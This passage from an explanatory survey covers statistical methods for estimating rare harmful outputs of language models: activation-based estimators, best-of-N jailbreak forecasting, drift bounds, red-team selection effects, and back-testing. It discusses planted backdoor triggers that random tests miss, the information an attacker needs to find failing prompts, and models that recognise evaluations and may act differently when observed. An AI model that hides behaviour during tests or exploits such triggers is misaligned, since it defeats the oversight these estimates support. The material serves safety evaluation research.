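Wu and Hilton nevertheless think that methods based on activations have more potential, and they explain why using the hash function SHA-256, which turns any text into a 256-bit string that looks random. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, and we want the probability of one particular string. Nobody can find a prompt that produces it, so importance sampling gives an estimate of zero. But anyone who understands that the function behaves like a random one can estimate the probability at 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without running the model.

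I think the example shows that estimating a probability can be easier than finding an instance, but it is less reassuring about planted triggers. Suppose the model from the earlier example hashes each prompt and compares the result with a stored value, which someone chose to match a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 10¹². Treating the hash as random still gives a probability of 10⁻⁷⁷, which is too low by a factor of about 10⁶⁵.

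The Alignment Research Center's essay accepts this point for functions that were selected rather than drawn at random. Xu proposes including information about the selection. Since training produced the network, a parallel process might start from an estimate for a random network and update it at every training step. For the planted phrase, the process would need a record of how the stored value got there.

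The essay gives a second example of an estimate that is wrong because it ignores how a value was computed. A network's first layer computes h(x), a complicated function that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time, and can't capture how h(x) depends on x, treats the two results as independent and estimates a 50% probability that they agree.

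### Reaching the rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid recombining parts of different activations. They use multilevel splitting, which writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Let s be the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so that the target wins when s reaches 0. For rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0,

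P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ the last level)

The technique comes from statistical physics. Stefan Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018 to estimate how often small random changes to an image would make a classifier fail. They moved through the space of images, which is continuous. Text can't be varied continuously, so Parulekar and Liu move through the space of activations instead.

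The method starts with 2,000 whitened activations from ordinary prompts. At each stage, it sets a level that about 40% of the activations exceed, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. Each copy then takes 900 small random steps to spread the copies out before the next stage. The rule for these steps favours activations that are plausible for the input distribution and rejects any step that falls below the current level. For a target probability of 10⁻⁸, this takes about 20 stages, since 0.4²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸.

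Ideal multilevel splitting gives the right answer on average for the distribution it samples from, which here is a fitted distribution rather than the real one. Parulekar and Liu used a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom for each whitened coordinate. They also assumed that the coordinates are independent, though a tester can replace that assumption with another.

The choice of tail made a large difference in a small test with 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal prompts. The estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for 11 tokens with a normal distribution, six with a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, one with five degrees, and none with three, the heaviest tail tested. A t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom has a shape parameter of ξ = 1/ν, so these settings correspond to ξ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.33. As with peaks over threshold, ordinary data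 barely distinguish these tails, but the extrapolation depends on which one is used. The choice mattered much less on two other input distributions.

Repeating the estimate does not expose such errors. Over five runs for the same token, the estimates typically varied by 25% or less, but the average error differed between tokens by a factor of 5 to 1,000.

### A different loss, a different winner

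Parulekar and Liu object to adjusting the estimates before scoring, because the adjustment uses true probabilities that no tester would have in practice. They score the raw estimates and change the loss so that a zero no longer costs infinity. Their shifted-power loss adds up a penalty over every value t between the estimate and the truth:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ |t − p| × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small shift ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the penalty is almost the same for underestimating and overestimating by the same factor, and larger values of α penalise underestimates more. With α = 2 and no shift, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

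The table shows what different errors cost for a true probability of 10⁻⁷, using the shifts from the paper.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero | 330 | 300,000 |

They then reran the benchmark with their own method and three of the original ones. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. These are the average losses over the eight input distributions.

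| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting has the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and is about level with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD has by far the lowest loss on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while multilevel splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes much too low. The higher α penalizes underestimates more heavily, so a few very low estimates are enough to give multilevel splitting the higher loss. The hexadecimal prompts account for over 90% of its loss on the two-layer model at α = 2. Without them, it would also have clearly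 beaten QLD on that model at α = 1.5.

The search methods came first in the original comparison but now come last because the scoring changed. The original comparison replaced their zero estimates with small positive numbers before scoring. Those estimates now count as zeros, with a penalty that depends on ε, and the methods' losses fall steeply as ε increases. The tables therefore show that these methods often find nothing, but the size of their losses means little beyond that. Whether a tester should prefer QLD's overestimates depends on how harmful an underestimate would be in a release decision.

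### How reliable is the reference?

Some of the measured error comes from the reference run, in which the rarest tokens appear only about four times each. Parulekar and Liu put the run's relative standard error at about 48% for a probability of 10⁻⁹, 15% for 10⁻⁸ and 5% for 10⁻⁷. The estimates are often wrong by factors of ten or more, so these errors are comparatively small, but they can affect a close ranking.

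Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison, excluding tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting no longer beat QLD on every model. Its advantage was largest for the rarest tokens and remained for tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, where the reference is fairly accurate. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times (a probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ or more), QLD was better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

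The comparison also leaves out computation. On the two-layer model, multilevel splitting took about 400 seconds per token and QLD took little more than one second. If we take the paper's figure for ITGIS as the time for 2¹⁶ forward passes, then estimating all 256 tokens of one input distribution by multilevel splitting takes roughly half as much computation as the 2³² passes of the reference run, which covers every token at once. Multilevel splitting would save much more computation for a tester who cares about only a few tokens, or about probabilities well below 10⁻⁹.

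### Activations that no text produces

Both QLD and multilevel splitting can count activations that no prompt could cause. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so prompts of limited length produce only a finite set of points in activation space. QLD may combine two parts of an activation that never occur together, and multilevel splitting may produce activations in the gaps between the points. If the region that leads to the catastrophic output contains only activations that no prompt could cause, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is positive.

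Fitting the distribution to real activations helps keep the samples near plausible ones, but Parulekar and Liu regard the gap as a fundamental limitation. They recommend checking the estimates against actual inputs, which is hard for events that nobody can find.

Allowing only activations that real inputs produce would not solve the problem either. Xu considers a function that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to equal 1 on exactly one of N inputs, when determining which is too hard to compute. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N). An estimate based only on real inputs must be zero unless someone has found an input that gives 1. So a useful method has to give some weight to possibilities that may not exist.

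### Estimating without any samples

The Alignment Research Center has since moved to a simpler kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, for which it can make estimates without sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 paper.) These networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each number, usually one that replaces negative values with 0. The networks are untrained, and their weights are random. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

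For a single unit, a textbook formula gives the average output exactly, in one step. If z has a standard normal distribution, the average of max(z, 0) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

For a whole network, Wu and colleagues summarize the distribution of activations with cumulants, which they carry forward from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The effect of multiplying by a matrix is easy to calculate. For the step that removes negative values, the researchers use a series approximation and keep only the terms up to a chosen order K. A higher K makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation.

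For small enough errors and a fixed number of layers, the method provably needs about n times less computation than naive sampling, where n is the number of units per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used max(z, 0). With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling at the highest order tested.

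For the rare-event test, the network's last step checked whether a number exceeded 3. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about 2 in a million, its relative error was below 30%. With n samples and a true probability of p, the relative error of naive sampling is 1/√(np), which here is 1/√0.01, or 1,000%. Guessing zero would be better than sampling, because its mean squared error is p², which is smaller than sampling's error of about p/n whenever p is below 1/n. The new method outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

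The efficiency figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the code.

The estimates can also be used to train a model, since they show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. A very rare, very harmful event may never occur during ordinary training, so the model doesn't learn to avoid it. Training on the event's calculated probability could still reduce the risk. So far, Wu and colleagues have only trained a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with 16, and ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

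### From random networks to trained ones

The method relies on the fact that activations in a wide random network are close to normally distributed. In a trained network, particular higher-order patterns may matter more than the averages and covariances, because training selects weights for a purpose. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the estimator would need some form of "advice" about which patterns to track, updated after each training step. This plan, a version of Xu's idea from 2024, has not yet been carried out.

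Even for very small trained networks, it is still too difficult to derive an estimate from the weights that matches sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the researchers would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* also sets a more modest general goal, which is to match sampling, and concedes that one cannot hope to beat it in full generality. Wu and colleagues conjecture that matching it is always possible for someone who knows how training produced the network. They call the conjecture bold, since it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Later in 2026, the center launched a public contest to improve its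 estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the contest still concerns random networks.

Parulekar and Liu's method works on trained language models, but the largest one tested had four layers and 512 activations per position. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per position. The prompts were random tokens rather than real requests. The event was also much simpler than a harmful answer. Whether one token scores highest depends on a single set of activations, but a harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and each token changes the input for the next. A judge also has to read the whole text. Xu's essay proposes treating the judge as additional layers of the network, which would make the calculation even longer.

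QLD will probably first be useful for failures that can be recognized from a single token, such as the first token of a secret password. It needs only the model's weights and a supply of ordinary prompts, not the probability of each prompt, so a developer could already try it on a large model with real traffic. For moderately rare outputs, the developer could compare its estimates with direct counts.

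## Do the estimates hold when someone searches for failures?

All the estimates so far, including those based on a model's activations, apply to prompts from a particular input distribution, and actual use can differ from that distribution in several ways. Someone who gets a refusal may try again, thousands of times if the attempts are automated. A more determined person may study the answers and work towards a prompt that causes a failure. The ordinary mix of questions also drifts as new topics and groups of users appear. An estimate from random testing carries over well to repeated attempts and fairly well to mild drift, but hardly at all to a search that learns from its results.

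### Trying the same request again

If every attempt at a request gets a harmful answer with the same probability p, independently of the others, the earlier formula for aggregate risk gives the chance of at least one harmful answer in N attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, so a prompt with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ would need about 690,000.

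Forecasting the average success rate across a set of requests requires the whole distribution of p, not just its average. Suppose one request has p = 0.2 and another has p = 0.0001. The average is about 0.1, and putting that into the formula gives nearly 100% after 100 attempts. But by then the first request is almost certain to have produced a harmful answer, while the second has only a 1% chance of having done so, so the average success rate is about 50%.

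Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

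and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

The power of N comes from the least vulnerable requests. After 1,000 attempts, a request with p = 0.01 has only a 4 in 100,000 chance of still being unbroken (without a single harmful answer), compared with 90% for a request with p = 0.0001. The unbroken requests are therefore mostly those with p below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p below a small value t is proportional to t^α, and setting t = 1/N gives N^(−α). A small α means that many requests are almost unbreakable, so the success rate climbs slowly. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, which contradicts its own formula.)

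### How well the forecast worked

Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They tested all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Each attack is a fixed random procedure that turns a request into a new prompt. For every combination they made 10,000 attempts per request, or about 19 million overall. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, fitted the Beta distribution, and forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts. They repeated the draw five times.

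The forecast starts from the share of requests still unbroken after the n attempts in the test:

share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A naive forecast, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns zero risk to any request with no harmful answer in 100 attempts, so it is almost always too low.

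The results for two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, show why a single attempt is a poor guide.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted α and β | 0.16 and 0.44 | 0.37 and 2.14 |
| Success rate after one attempt, from the fit | 27% | 15% |
| Naive forecast for 1,000 attempts | 63% | 77% |
| Beta forecast for 1,000 attempts | 74% | 89% |
| Actual rate after 1,000 attempts | 75% | 93% |

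Attack A is better at first, but attack B overtakes it at 15 attempts. Attack A has more requests on which it almost never works.

The method can also forecast how many attempts an attacker needs. In three combinations, attackers needed 484, 320 and 223 attempts to break 95% of the requests, and the forecasts from 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197. Testers can also use fewer requests than the full benchmark's 159. The average error was 1.7 points with all 159 requests, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

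Errors in percentage points look small when success rates are close to 100%. In one combination the forecast was 99.71% and the true rate 99.97%, so the forecast share of unbroken requests was about ten times too high. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which would lead a developer to underestimate the risk. The Beta distribution also passed a test of fit in only nine combinations. In the others, too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1.

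Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100 is a tenfold extrapolation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested a hundredfold one, from 100 attempts to 10,000, using 400 harmful prompts and two Qwen2.5 models. The Beta forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. A rival forecast, which assumes that success rates are roughly log-normal, was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both. Biroli argues that the unbroken share does not follow a fixed power of N. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, and showed no sign of leveling off.

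The last part of such a curve reflects the benchmark more than the model. Once attackers have broken nearly every request in a finite set, the remaining share depends on the hardest one and falls exponentially. Biroli thinks this explains why other researchers have reported a switch to exponential growth. If some requests are unbreakable, the curve has a ceiling below 100%. Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula with such a ceiling, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish p = 0 from p = 10⁻⁵, so the choice of version is an assumption.

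The judge also affects these rates. People who read a sample of the answers in Biroli's study agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags, but with 79% of a stricter judge's. The log-normal forecast was about as accurate with either judge, so the method seems sound, but the rates it forecasts are not rates of real harm.

The average success rate at large N depends on the most resistant requests. If one dangerous answer to any request would be a disaster, the developer should look instead at the most vulnerable requests, which the forecasts of worst-query risk are based on.

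### When ordinary use drifts

Now suppose that the prompts change but nobody is trying to cause a failure. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in testing and Q(x) its probability in later use. If no prompt has become more than M times likelier, so that Q(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every x, then

failure rate under Q = Σ Q(x) × p(x) ≤ M × Σ P(x) × p(x) = M × failure rate under P

where p(x) is the elicitation probability. If a news story makes some questions ten times as common, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ can rise to 10⁻⁸ at most.

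Theorists use the same condition to describe an opponent with limited power. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that makes a series of predictions while an opponent chooses how to generate each example, after seeing everything so far. The opponent cannot make any example more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a known base distribution, so 1/σ plays the role of M. The paper uses an earlier result that, with high probability, T examples from such an opponent can be treated as part of a collection of about T/σ random draws from that distribution. Applied to language models, this suggests that N prompts from a user limited to a factor M are roughly no worse than M × N ordinary prompts, so a tester could allow for such a user by forecasting the worst-query risk for a deployment M times as large.

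The difficulty is that real drift includes prompts that could never have come up in testing, such as questions about a product that didn't exist yet. For these, M is infinite. If they make up a share η of the new traffic and the rest stays within the factor M, the bound becomes

failure rate under Q ≤ M × failure rate under P + η

With a tested rate of 10⁻⁹, M = 10 and η = 0.1%, the limit is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the new prompts. Those prompts may be safe, but the old test gives no information about them. Frequent tests on recent traffic keep η small.

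A change in the share of harmful requests is easier to handle, because the overall rate of harmful answers changes in proportion to that share if the wording of the requests stays the same. Feng and colleagues consider traffic in which a share h of the prompts are attempts at one request. They replace N with N × h in their formula. With α = 0.37, a tenfold increase in h then reduces the chance that the request is still unbroken by a factor of only 2.3. But they warn that α and β describe one set of requests, one attack, one model and one judge, and may change if any of those does.

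### How little a search has to find

An attacker who chooses prompts can make a failing prompt billions of times likelier than it was in testing, so the M-fold bound is useless here. Information theory gives a better idea of how much choosing is necessary. Suppose that a fraction p of prompts, weighted by their probability in testing, always cause a failure and the rest never do. If the attacker sends only the failing ones, in their original proportions, each becomes 1/p times as likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which earlier measured how far training had moved a model, is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over the attacker's prompts, so here it is

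ln(1/p)

This is the smallest divergence that any way of failing every time can have. For p = 10⁻⁹, it is ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is about 30 bits, or 30 choices between two equally likely options, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

A very short text can carry 30 bits. One token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, so two carry 33. Tokens in ordinary prose are more predictable, but if each carried only 5 bits, six tokens would be enough. The planted phrase in the earlier trigger example, with a probability of 10⁻¹², needs 40 bits.

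Partial selection requires an even smaller shift in the prompt distribution. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) gives the highest probability a rare event can reach if the new distribution stays within a given divergence of the old one. For a limit of δ nats, this is about δ/ln(1/p) when the original probability p is tiny. For p = 10⁻⁹, solving the exact equation gives a failure rate of about 6% at one nat and 0.7% at a tenth of a nat. An attacker can reach these rates by sending mostly ordinary prompts and a few selected ones.

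The fitted tail doesn't protect against this either. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, prove that any KL limit, however small, allows distributions with far heavier tails than the fitted one. For an exponential tail (ξ = 0), these include tails that fall only as 1/x² (ξ = 0.5). Limiting the Rényi divergence, the stricter penalty mentioned earlier, gives more useful results. At order 2, the worst case has twice the fitted ξ, so 0.1 becomes 0.2. Higher orders bring the worst case closer to the fitted tail, and infinite order corresponds to the M-fold bound, which leaves ξ unchanged.

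The number of bits measures how specific the choice of prompt is, not how much work it takes to find. At p = 10⁻⁹, an attacker who tries random prompts and learns only whether each one failed needs about a billion attempts. If each answer revealed which half of the remaining prompts contained the failures, 30 attempts would be enough. Real searches fall somewhere in between, depending on how much the attacker learns from each answer. If a model's refusals weaken gradually, an attacker can see which prompts come closer to a failure, and graded severity scores give attackers and testers the same kind of information. A planted trigger without near misses offers no such guidance.

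Selection also helps only if the probability of failure varies between prompts. If every prompt had an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹, choosing among them would make no difference. The experiments on rewording suggest that these probabilities vary widely in real models, since harmless changes of wording raised some of them by several orders of magnitude.

### What a tail estimate guarantees

If a tester has correctly estimated a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per query, someone who sends a million prompts from the same distribution, without learning from the answers, has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a failure. The M-fold bound extends the estimate to any drift whose size the developer can limit.

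It even says something about individual prompts, provided that they are common. A prompt's share of the traffic times its elicitation probability cannot exceed the total failure rate, so

p(x) ≤ failure rate / P(x)

If a prompt makes up one query in a million, the model can fail on it at most once in 1,000 attempts on average. For a prompt rarer than one in a billion, the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Most prompts longer than a few words are that rare, so the estimate sets no limit on the failure rate for nearly everything an attacker might write.

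An estimated failure rate can rule out every dangerous prompt only if it is lower than the probability of any single prompt. If prompts are random strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the failure rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to rule out a string that always causes a failure. No method described here can reliably estimate a rate that low for a language model. Even if one could, the result would cover only 20-token prompts.

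### Why searched failures can't join the random sample

Developers usually sample outputs at random and also use a red team, a group of people or programs that looks for failures. Extreme value theory assumes independent draws from one distribution, as Blanchet and Murthy explain, so the red team's severe outputs don't belong in the GPD fit, even when the random sample contains very few. The red team's outputs depend on one another, because each success suggests the next attempt, and they were selected for being severe.

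The earlier worked example shows how much this can distort the estimate. In that example, 500 random outputs exceeded the threshold of 2, and the estimated probability of a score above 10 was 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. If a red team adds 50 outputs that score about 9, the average excess rises from 1 to about 1.5, and with ξ kept at 0, the estimate rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 18 times higher. If the red team works longer and adds 500 such outputs, the estimate is about 1.3%. The model is the same in all three cases, so the differences between the estimates reflect how long the red team worked.

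The pooled fit can also give estimates that are too low. If the search finds many variants of one failure with nearly the same score, a fit that estimates ξ may produce a bounded tail, which assigns zero probability to anything much worse.

Importance sampling is also a deliberate search for failures, but it records how likely each output was under the altered distribution, so the estimate can be corrected for the change. Nobody knows how likely a red teamer was to think of a particular prompt, so red-team results can't be reweighted to match a random sample.

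A partial remedy is to treat one fixed, randomised attack as the input distribution. The tester chooses the attack in advance, draws each prompt independently, and doesn't adjust the procedure in response to the answers. The scores are then independent, as a tail fit requires, and the fit estimates how often this attack would cause a given level of harm. Feng and colleagues and Biroli work this way. Jones and colleagues in effect do the same when they forecast from model-generated prompts, because the model that writes the prompts is a fixed random source.

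Biroli excludes searches that build each attempt on the last, because those attempts aren't independent. A tester could still include them by treating each whole search as one draw. If a program runs from scratch 1,000 times, with the same budget and new random choices each time, the highest score from each run gives 1,000 independent values, and a GPD can describe their tail. This takes 1,000 full searches, and the estimate holds only for that program and budget. A better attack developed later would be a new input distribution, and testers could infer little about it from the old estimate. Testers who try several attacks should also report an estimate for each, because picking the worst result afterwards is another form of selection.

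### An earlier attempt with image classifiers

Researchers had a similar dispute about image classifiers in 2018. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph can often be fooled by a change too small for people to notice. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size is enough, but a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. To get a score that didn't depend on any attack, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used extreme value theory to estimate the size below which no change could fool the classifier.

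Their score, called CLEVER, uses the steepest slope near an image to estimate how large a change must be to swap the image's label. Suppose the correct label leads a wrong one by 6 points, and small changes to the image reduce this lead by at most 20 points per unit of change. Then any change that swaps the two labels must have a size of at least 6/20 = 0.3. The lead can be read directly from the network, but the steepest slope has to be estimated. CLEVER takes 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, measures the slope at each point, and keeps the highest from every batch. It then fits the distribution of maxima for bounded tails (ξ below 0) to these 500 values and uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as the steepest slope.

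The curve passed a test of fit for nearly every image. For most images the score was also smaller than any successful change an attack had found, as a lower limit should be. But on Inception-v3, one of three large networks in the study, the score was larger than a successful change for 15 to 25% of the images, depending on the wrong label the attack aimed for. On the other two networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues noted that the gaps between the score and the change were fairly small, but each of these scores is a proven overestimate of robustness.

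*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error could be arbitrarily large. Adding a step that rounds the input to one of 255 levels barely changes a network's behavior and leaves it just as easy to fool, but makes its output flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points land on the flat parts, so CLEVER finds slopes of zero and rates the network as extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with very short, steep ramps satisfies the theory's requirement that slopes be finite, but the random points still miss the ramps. If the ramps covered a billionth of the space, 512,000 random points would have about a 0.05% chance of hitting one. Nothing in the method would warn the user that the estimated bound was not a true bound.

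Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers, who have full access to the network and know about any rounding step. Because rounding barely changes the input, a designer can ignore it when calculating the slopes. The team tested this on 100 images with a 121-layer network. For randomly chosen wrong labels, the average score was 0.36 without either rounding or image compression, 0.26 with rounding and 0.28 with compression, so the flat parts no longer inflated it. They concluded that this resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

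The reply solves the staircase problem, but only because the designer knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knew of the problem might be able to remove it, and he objected mainly to failures that nobody notices. A later comparison supports both sides. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) checked CLEVER's slope estimates against a method with guaranteed bounds and found an average error of about −1%. But at one point in the training of one network, CLEVER estimated a slope of about 127, compared with less than 4 at every other point. This error made the network look less robust than it was, and only the guaranteed method could show that the value was wrong. CLEVER is still used to estimate slopes, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, includes it.

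Random samples miss a planted trigger in a language model for the same reason that they miss the steep ramps.

### Models that recognise a test

Even without an attacker, samples are unrepresentative if a model behaves differently in tests. GPT-5.2's ability to recognise tests, described earlier, is not unusual. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts by the internal activations of all six models studied. However, models that recognise a test may not act on it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that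 differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. These results are reassuring only about common behaviours. If a model fails once in a million queries in tests, a rise of only 0.1 percentage points in deployment would make failures about 1,000 times more frequent. Larger samples do not help, because they only measure behaviour under test more precisely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

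## How can an estimate be checked and used in a release decision?

The most direct way to check an estimate for ordinary traffic is a back-test. The tester collects a large sample, hides most of it, forecasts the worst hidden outputs from the small visible part, and compares the forecast with the hidden data. The tester must choose the threshold and the scale of the scores from the visible part alone, because choices made after looking at the hidden part would make the method look better than it is.

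A tester with a million outputs can split them into ten groups of 100,000 and, in each group, use 1,000 visible outputs to forecast the 99,000 hidden ones. This gives ten independent forecasts, each extrapolating by a factor of about 100. Using 1,000 visible outputs to forecast the rest of the million extrapolates by a factor of about 1,000, but gives only one forecast to check.

The tester should measure both the size of the errors and how often the intervals contain the hidden result. For 95% intervals, this should be about 95% of the time. Ten successes in ten checks are weak evidence of that, since intervals that contain the result only 75% of the time would pass all ten in about 6% of cases. It takes 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the intervals contain the result at least 95% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

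The intervals must also allow for chance variation in the hidden data. Even if the tester knows that the tail is exponential and knows σ exactly, the highest hidden score can easily fall from 1.3σ below the forecast level to 3.7σ above it. A single maximum is therefore a weak test, and counting the hidden outputs above several high levels uses more of the data.

A back-test also needs a simple forecast for comparison. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the preceding model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 types, but no more accurate on average. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast. The predictions were fixed before the researchers looked at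 the outcomes, but they included a software change made after the release, so they were not quite a forecast made in advance.

### Why success over three orders of magnitude is not enough for six

An extrapolation error too small to notice over a factor of 1,000, roughly as far as Jones and colleagues tested, can become large over a factor of a million. Suppose a tester assumes an exponential tail (ξ = 0), but the true ξ is 0.05. The table shows the effect of extrapolating from ordinary exceedances to events a thousand or a million times rarer.

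| How much rarer | Forecast level above the threshold | True level | Error in the probability of reaching the true level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times | 6.9σ | 8.3σ | 4 times too low |
| 1 million times | 13.8σ | 19.9σ | 440 times too low |

The 1.3σ gap in the first row is well within the normal scatter of a single maximum, so the method would probably pass a back-test that used only the worst hidden output. But the method would understate the probability of the rarer event by a factor of several hundred.

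A back-test will also usually miss a trigger that is too rare to appear in the hidden data. Testers can still check whether the error grows with the extrapolation factor by running back-tests at factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. When Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two prompt-writing models, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. If the error grows steadily over the range testers can check, they have good reason not to extrapolate beyond it.

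### An older argument about software

Engineers faced the same gap between tests and requirements when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. On average, testers would wait over a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

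They then asked whether extrapolating a trend could shorten the test. As researchers removed bugs from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages. A straight line through the logarithms of these values implied that the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing, so nobody could make all the repairs or check that the trend continued.

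Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once instead of waiting for flights to end. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that cheaper computing had already made long tests easier to run for other software. More of the doubt is then about whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers (for a language model, the judge) is right.

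In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raise a more basic objection to extrapolation. Engineers can often test a physical structure under heavier loads than it will meet in use, and infer that it is safe under normal ones. Software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. For language models, this objection applies fully to planted triggers, but less to refusals that weaken gradually.

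### What clean tests say about future use

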